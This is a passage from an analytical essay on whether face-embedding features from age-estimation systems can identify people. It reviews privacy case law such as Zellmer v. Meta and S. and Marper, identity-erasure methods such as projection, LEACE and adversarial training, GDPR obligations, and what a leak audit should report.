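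The commissioners did not test how well the stored numbers could identify visitors. They relied on what FaceNet was built to do, which was reasonable for a face recogniser, but the same reasoning would not work for an encoder trained only on age. An engineering professor commissioned by the company concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. The professor had seen only parts of the program's code and a few letters, not the database, and an audit of a vendor's code can easily miss data that a contractor keeps.

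In the overview of their findings, the commissioners describe a system that used face recognition software to convert faces into numbers, then used those numbers to assess age and gender. This qualifies Marshalkin's statement that no deployed age estimator is built on a frozen face recogniser, although the statement may be true today. The commissioners' more detailed account is less clear, and mostly presents FaceNet as a way to tell apart several people standing in front of one map.

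The same investigation reached the opposite conclusion about Wi-Fi. Cadillac Fairview tracked visitors' phones by a code derived from each device, and its contractor could in theory have linked the locations to people who had logged in with their names. The commissioners accepted that these locations were not personal information. The contractor had scrambled the device codes and separated the databases, its contract and an industry code prohibited it from linking them, and learning someone's approximate position in a shopping centre was not worth breaking those rules. Under Canadian law, information is personal only if there is a "serious possibility" of identifying someone, so a theoretical capability was not enough. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation give such contractual bans less weight.

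### Face signatures that "cannot identify"

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature cropped each face it found, turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature, and compared that with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition. If one matched, Facebook suggested a name. It deleted the signature immediately, whether or not it found a match. Zellmer sued under BIPA, the Illinois law on biometric data, because Facebook had not asked for his consent.

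In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects people even if they have no relationship with the company, but that it did not cover Zellmer's face signature. BIPA's definition does not mention accuracy, but the court reasoned that an identifier must be able to identify someone, so the law does not cover a scan of face geometry that cannot do so.

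The Ninth Circuit said fairly clearly that this is a capability test. It relied on *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a case about face scans in Apple's Photos app. Apple argued that it did not use the scans to identify anyone, but the Illinois federal court rejected that defence because BIPA applies if the scans *could* identify a person. An appeals court later vacated the judgment on other grounds, but the Ninth Circuit still found its reasoning particularly persuasive. Under this reading, Yoti's successful argument about purpose would fail.

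Meta won on the evidence. One of its product managers declared that nobody can reverse-engineer a face signature and that people who do not use Facebook remain anonymous to the company. The plaintiff, Zellmer, replied that the signatures could predict age and gender, among other things. The court answered that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of candidates, and that Facebook had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

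The court's reasoning about reverse engineering is unconvincing as a general account of embeddings. A recogniser can identify a face by comparing embeddings, as Facebook did for its users, without reconstructing the face. Facebook could not name Zellmer because it had no template of him, not because his signature contained too little information. If someone had kept the signature and later processed a named photograph of him with the same software, the two signatures might well have matched. Zellmer offered no evidence of this, and the court limited its conclusion to "the record before us".

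The ICO would probably have classified the signature differently, because its test does not depend on what else the holder has. Under that test, a signature good enough to match a user should also be biometric data when it comes from a non-user's face.

Lawyers largely agree on the facts but are unsure how far the ruling will reach. Mintz (2024), in *String of Numbers or Identifier*, reads it as based partly on the point that nobody could later turn the signature into an identifier. On that reading, immediate deletion should help a company, because deleted numbers cannot identify anyone later. But the court expressly left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that a federal court in California is not ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois law, and that other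 courts may not follow the ruling.

### When the fear of later use counts

Two European judgments concern data that a state had collected for one purpose and might use for another. Both courts had to decide whether a use that had not yet happened was legally relevant, though neither case involved a neural network.

In the first case, the British police had kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of S. and Marper, two suspects who had not been convicted. The cell samples were the most sensitive because they contained far more genetic information than the police needed for a profile. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found no violation. According to the law journal note *S. v. United Kingdom* (2010), Lord Steyn's reasons included that the police kept the material only for fighting crime and that it was of no use without a matching print or sample from a crime scene.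 According to Counsel's *Marper goes Europe*, the courts could look at the matter again if the police ever used the samples more widely.

In its unanimous judgment in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people may legitimately worry about what the authorities could learn from stored cell samples in future, given how fast genetics and information technology were developing. The court took this concern into account when deciding whether storing the samples interfered with private life, even though the wider use had not yet happened.

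The British government pointed out to the European Court of Human Rights that a fingerprint means nothing to an untrained eye without another print to compare it with. The judges agreed but found this irrelevant, since a fingerprint contains unique information that allows precise identification in many circumstances. This reasoning is close to the opposite of that in *Zellmer*, where the lack of a template to compare with helped Meta.

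Future capability helped to establish an interference with private life, but a state can still justify an interference. The UK lost because it kept the material of unconvicted people systematically and indefinitely, which the court found disproportionate. The judges also recalled an earlier case, *Friedl*, about anonymous photographs of people at a demonstration. The photographs could obviously have been used to identify people, but keeping them had not interfered with private life, largely because the authorities had not entered them into a data-processing system or tried to identify anyone.

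The second case, *Schwarz vs Bochum* (2013), began when the German city of Bochum refused to issue a passport to a man named Schwarz unless he gave his fingerprints, as EU law required. He challenged that requirement before the Court of Justice of the EU. One fear in the case was that governments would collect the prints in a central database and use them for other purposes.

According to EU Reporter's summary of the judgment, the Court recognised that comparing prints found in a place with those in a database could show whether a particular person had been there, and so allow the authorities to monitor people indirectly. But the EU regulation permitted states to store the prints only in the passport, which stays with its holder, and to use them only to check the passport and the holder's identity. Because the regulation provided no legal basis for a central database, the risk of one could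 not make it invalid, although people could challenge a national law that created such a database. Privacy First's headline, *EU court bans central storage of fingerprints*, overstates the judgment, because the Court did not prohibit central storage.

The result in *Schwarz* depended on both the limited purpose and the limited storage. The two judgments can be reconciled because the British police already held the samples and could analyse them again at any time, whereas a government that wanted to search passport prints would first have had to collect them in a different way. An operator that keeps embeddings is in a similar position to the police. One that discards them at once is closer to the passport office, but only as long as nobody changes the system.

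The 2015 follow-up case *Willems* shows that dismissing such fears as premature does not guarantee a remedy once they come true. The Court held that the passport regulation did not limit how national governments used the fingerprints for other purposes. Peers (2015), who calls the judgment "appalling", explains that the Court therefore did not apply the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights either. It also declined to examine the data protection directive of the time because the national court had not asked about it. People would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights.

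### No ruling on a new head

None of these authorities had to decide how the law applies when someone trains a new head on frozen features. Marshalkin knows of no enforcement action even about the features that an ordinary age estimator computes and discards, and found no formal action against age estimation providers in 2024 or 2025. The most relevant recent decision, the CNIL's position on tobacco shops, did not depend on an unused capability.

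The systems also differed in how much somebody would have had to do to identify a person:

| Case | What identification would have required | What carried the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | An ordinary search | Purpose, capability and storage together |
| BriefCam | Using a function already in the software | One actual use, and capability |
| Cadillac Fairview | Comparing the stored numbers with those of a known face | Capability and storage |
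| *Zellmer* | Keeping the signature and obtaining a named photograph | Capability, which the plaintiff failed to prove |
| Yoti | Unknown, because the ICO did not examine it | Purpose |
| Tobacco shops | Unknown, because the CNIL did not decide the point | Proportionality |
| *S. and Marper* | Comparing stored prints or profiles with a trace | Storage and proportionality |
| *Schwarz* | Creating a database that the regulation did not provide for | Purpose and storage |

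In BriefCam, Cadillac Fairview and *Zellmer*, the software already contained a face recogniser, though the authorities disagreed about its legal significance. Retraining an age estimator to identify people means building a face recogniser, so it would be a stretch to cite BriefCam as showing that every shop must prevent such retraining. Cadillac Fairview is a better guide for a shop that stores embeddings, provided somebody first shows that those embeddings can identify people.

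All eight cases also involve organisations that processed or stored data about people, so none addresses someone who holds only an encoder's weights. For stored features, *Zellmer* suggests that the outcome may depend on which side brings test results to court. Zellmer had none, but a plaintiff suing over an age estimator like Sumsub's could cite Marshalkin's own measurements.

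## What technical and organisational safeguards can prevent

A vendor that wants to prevent people from being identified from its features can try to remove the identity information, or it can control who gets the features and the encoder. Removing the information would be more thorough, but no published method removes all of it.

### Projecting identity out of an embedding

George and colleagues propose a way to remove identity from embeddings without retraining the encoder. They take labelled photographs of 320 people and average each person's embeddings, which cancels out much of the variation in lighting, pose and background. They then subtract the overall average from each person's average and find the directions in which the results differ most. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then multiplying an embedding by

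$$P = I - UU^{\top}$$

removes everything that lies along them.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and we had two photographs each of Anna and Ben:

| Photograph | Embedding | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, bright light | (7, 1) | (4, −3) |
| Anna, dim light | (−1, 7) | (−4, 3) |
| Ben, bright light | (1, −7) | (4, −3) |
| Ben, dim light | (−7, −1) | (−4, 3) |

Anna's average is (3, 4), Ben's is (−3, −4), and the overall average is zero. The two people differ along a single direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, so

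$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the projection, the embeddings show whether the light was bright or dim but not who was in the picture. (George and colleagues also rescale each result to length one, which the example leaves out.)

Real faces differ in many more directions. George and colleagues remove 192 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. The calculation also needs photographs labelled by identity, so a vendor that never wanted to recognise anyone would first have to obtain a face recognition dataset.

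### How much identity remains

The table shows the share of true matches that a linear head accepted before and after projection, at a target false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%.

| Encoder | CelebA-20 | VGGFace2-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% → 13.0% | 14.1% → 2.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% → 4.4% | 4.5% → 0.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% → 2.8% | 5.6% → 0.5% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% → 4.4% | 1.6% → 1.5% |

George and colleagues describe the result as "near-chance", which is too generous for CLIP, though the projection clearly helped on VGGFace2-20. Chance at this FMR is about 0.01%, so 13.0% is about 1,300 times chance and even 0.5% is 50 times. If an intruder searched 10,000 projected CLIP embeddings at the performance measured on CelebA-20, about one search in eight would find the right person, along with about one wrong name.

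These figures are as noisy as the rest of the audit. In a sensitivity analysis on CelebA-20, CLIP's rate fell from 7.3% to 3.5%. In one test on VGGFace2-20, with one labelled photograph per person, a projection calculated from the other dataset appeared to raise CLIP's rate from 3.5% to 13.0%.

George and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the head. On CelebA-20 with CLIP, it accepted 26.9% of true matches before projection and 0.5% afterwards. But a neural network should perform roughly as well as a linear head, which still accepted 13.0% after projection. The 0.5% may therefore reflect how this network was trained more than what the embeddings contain. George and colleagues caution that the test does not guarantee protection against non-linear attacks.

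The projection has little effect on performance in other tasks. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 kept between 93% and 101% of their accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures. SSCD kept only 83% to 85%, but it is designed to find copied images, and on that task it kept 95% of its recall for the top result.

### Why age is harder to keep

George and colleagues did not test age estimation, which the projection could damage more. If most of a person's photographs in the dataset were taken within a few years, people's average embeddings differ by age as well as identity, so the projection may remove the direction that the age head uses. A vendor could avoid this by estimating age from the original embedding and projecting it only before storage.

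*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a yes-or-no task is correlated with a sensitive yes-or-no attribute, no method can block every linear prediction of the attribute, both in the whole population and among people with the same task label, without also destroying the linear signal for the task. In chest X-rays, for example, hiding whether a patient had a chest tube lowered the score for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

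He and colleagues hide the tube only among patients with the same diagnosis, which kept the score at 0.87 with similar protection against the best attack they tried. An age estimator could perhaps similarly remove only the information that distinguishes people of the same age. They did not test this, and identity has far more than two values.

### What stronger probes recover

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a related method of the same name. The paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average embedding. The method makes these averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

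People can still be told apart when their averages are equal. After projection, Anna's two photographs lie at -5 and 5. Suppose Ben's lay at -1 and 1. Both averages would be zero, and no single cut-off would separate the two people. But a small neural network can learn the rule "further than 3 from zero", which would pick out both of Anna's photographs and neither of Ben's.

He and colleagues measured this effect by applying LEACE to face embeddings from four general-purpose encoders and then trying to recover attributes such as smiling, using the same score as for the X-rays. On the data used to calculate the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics guarantees. On new faces it scored between 0.54 and 0.55, but a neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A vendor could truthfully publish the 0.5 even though most of the information was still there. Recovering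 identity is a different task, so these numbers do not apply to it, but a linear guarantee has the same weakness there.

Some methods are also designed to resist non-linear classifiers. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that earlier ones, including some that fine-tune the whole model, still leaked information they were meant to remove. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also notes that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees. Akbari and colleagues' own method removes non-linear traces gradually, and they measure how much usefulness is lost in the process. They developed it for language models and attributes such as gender, so it is unclear how well it would hide thousands of individual faces.

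### Training an encoder against an identity classifier

Another approach changes the encoder itself. During training, the developer attaches a second head that tries to name the person in each photograph. The second head learns to reduce its own error, $L_{\text{identity}}$, while the encoder learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

The encoder therefore improves by doing its own task well and by making the second head fail. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on hiding identity.

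In *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding*, Ning, Salah and Onal Ertugrul (2024) applied identity adversarial training to a network that detects facial muscle movements. Before this training, a linear head on the network's frozen features could identify the people in the dataset with 83% accuracy. They report that the training reduced this accuracy significantly, while detection improved slightly, from 66.6% to 67.1% on one benchmark's combined measure of precision and recall. The datasets contained at most 140 people, and the network had apparently been using their identities as a shortcut.

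An older experiment on speech is less encouraging. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) trained a speech recogniser against a classifier that identified 251 speakers. The classifier's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 2.5%. But when they tested verification on speakers outside the training data, the equal error rate (where the FMR and the false non-match rate are the same) fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, meaning that new speakers had become slightly easier to recognise. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been trained on too few speakers, or that identifying known speakers may be too different from comparing unknown ones. A vendor that tested only on the people in its training data would miss this problem.

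*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) describes a method meant to make an encoder hard to reuse without removing the information. The method shapes the features so that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes slow progress on an unwanted task. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the earlier paper's criterion does not by itself ensure slow training. An adversary can also avoid gradient descent for some linear heads by calculating them directly with a formula.

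### Safeguards against each kind of access

What a safeguard prevents depends on what the adversary already has:

| Safeguard | Adversary has stored embeddings | Adversary can query an interface that returns embeddings | Adversary has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after the encoder | Makes searches less reliable | Same, if the operator projects before replying | None, because they can leave it out |
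| Training against an identity classifier | May help | May help | May help until they adjust the encoder |
| Deleting features after use | Leaves nothing to steal | None | None |
| Processing on the device | Avoids a central file | Needs no such interface | Makes theft easier, because every device holds a copy |
| Encryption | Protects the file while the key is safe | Protects other users' replies, not the adversary's own | Protects a stored copy, but not from someone with the key |
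| Restricted release of weights | Makes it harder to name people, but not to link visits | None | Prevents new copies, but cannot recall old ones |
| Licence terms | Deter customers who fear being caught | Same | Same |
| Leak-testing | Shows how dangerous the file is | Shows whether to return embeddings at all | Shows the risk before release |

A vendor could build the projection into the encoder's last layer so that nobody can simply switch it off. But someone with the weights can attach a new head to an earlier layer. *LEACE* describes how to erase a concept from every layer of a language model, but an adversary could remove the erasure steps or retrain the network.

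For a shop, deleting the features is the most effective of these measures because it works however good the adversary's head is. But the deletion has to be carried out, and at Cadillac Fairview it was not. A written ban on keeping features may not be enough, since the CNIL did not accept a mere ban on face recognition in the BriefCam case.

Processing on the device keeps customers' photographs off the vendor's server but puts the model's weights in every shop. For an age estimator this is usually the better choice, because the weights are of little use to a thief, while a stolen central file of photographs or embeddings could expose many customers at once.

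Encryption protects against outsiders. Ni and colleagues recommend encrypting embeddings with a key that stays with the user, so that an adversary who intercepts the embeddings cannot read them. Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare embeddings without decrypting them, and add a second layer of protection in case the key leaks. But their system is meant to hide age, gender and ethnicity while keeping face identification possible, so it would not stop a shop that wanted to identify its own customers.

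Changing the encoder does not alter embeddings that a shop has already stored. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) found a similar limit when altering a face recogniser to stop it linking photographs of chosen people. The forgetting stayed incomplete as long as a gallery still held templates built from their linked images. A projection is more practical here, because the shop can apply it to the stored embeddings without the original photographs. The shop would then have to delete the unprojected embeddings and every backup of them.

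Licence terms are most useful against a company that has auditors and a reputation to lose. He et al. recommend data use agreements and access restrictions when non-linear attacks are a concern, because their method cannot stop these attacks, but neither measure would do much against a thief.

### What the GDPR asks of the shop

Three articles of the GDPR require some of these measures. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their processing, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, they may process only the personal data necessary for each purpose, which also limits how long they store the data and who can access them. An age check needs the features only until it has estimated the age, so a shop would find it hard to justify keeping them. If it had a good reason to keep some, such as investigating wrong estimates, it could not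 easily argue that a projection is too expensive, because George and colleagues say it adds less than a millisecond of processing time.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. It mentions encryption and regular testing of security measures. It does not directly protect weights that contain no personal data. But if a shop keeps embeddings, a thief needs the encoder to search them by photograph, so storing the encoder separately is a sensible part of securing the embeddings.

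Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The article lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area as one example. A chain that filmed all its customers would probably need an assessment, but a single till camera that runs only when someone buys alcohol might not. The assessment must cover the risks to people and the measures to address those risks, and a careful controller would consider what an employee or intruder could do with the features.

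None of these articles applies to a vendor merely because it made the encoder. Recital 78 says only that producers should be encouraged to consider data protection. But a vendor that processes the shop's images on its own server is usually a processor, and Article 28 allows the shop to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The shop can therefore ask for the results of a leak test before signing the contract.

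On 17 September 2026, the EDPB gave online platforms more specific advice, which was to avoid age checks that "enable unambiguous online identification of their users". The word "enable" suggests that the EDPB is concerned with what an age check makes possible as well as what the platform intends. The advice probably does not rule out every estimator whose features carry some information about identity, because the identification has to be "unambiguous", and even Sumsub's features would probably not allow that without a new head. A platform that deletes the features and returns only whether the user is old enough would be in a stronger position than one that keeps them and argues about error rates.

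### What a useful audit would publish

An audit that finds "no identity leakage" means little unless it describes the attack that failed. The two studies that disagreed so widely about DINOv3 had used different heads, training data and error rates. A useful audit would publish at least:

- **The probes.** It should compare raw embeddings and train linear and non-linear heads, including one that can choose among regions of the image, and report the most successful attack.
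- **The labelled data.** It should give the number of people and photographs used to train each head, and confirm that nobody in the test was also in the training data.
- **The layers.** It should train new heads on several layers, not only on the last one as Marshalkin did.
- **The error rates.** It should give the false non-match rate at several FMRs, with the number of comparisons, and how often the right person appears among the first ten or 100 results of a search.

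The number of comparisons determines which claims the audit can support. If $n$ independent comparisons of different people produce no false match, the highest FMR that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

$$(1 - \text{FMR})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{FMR} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the false match rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 comparisons without a single false match. A test using the 3,000 pairs of different people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) can only show that the rate is below about 0.1%. Comparing every photograph with every other gives many more pairs, although they are not fully independent.

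The audit should also allow for uncertainty in the measured error rates. For a leak test, the cautious choice is the lower end of the plausible range for the false non-match rate, because the people on camera are safer when the recogniser fails to match them. The FIDO Alliance uses the upper end of the plausible range of error rates when it certifies login devices, so that a bad device does not pass because of a lucky test.

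Some groups can also remain easy to identify even when the average risk is low. George and colleagues warn that an unbalanced dataset may distort their projection, so an audit should report results separately by sex, age group and skin tone where the data allow it. An independent auditor could run all these tests under a confidentiality agreement and publish the results without releasing the weights.

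The vendor would need to repeat the audit whenever it retrained the encoder, and from time to time as attacks improved. But if someone has already copied a file of embeddings, a later audit can only show how much that person can now learn from it.
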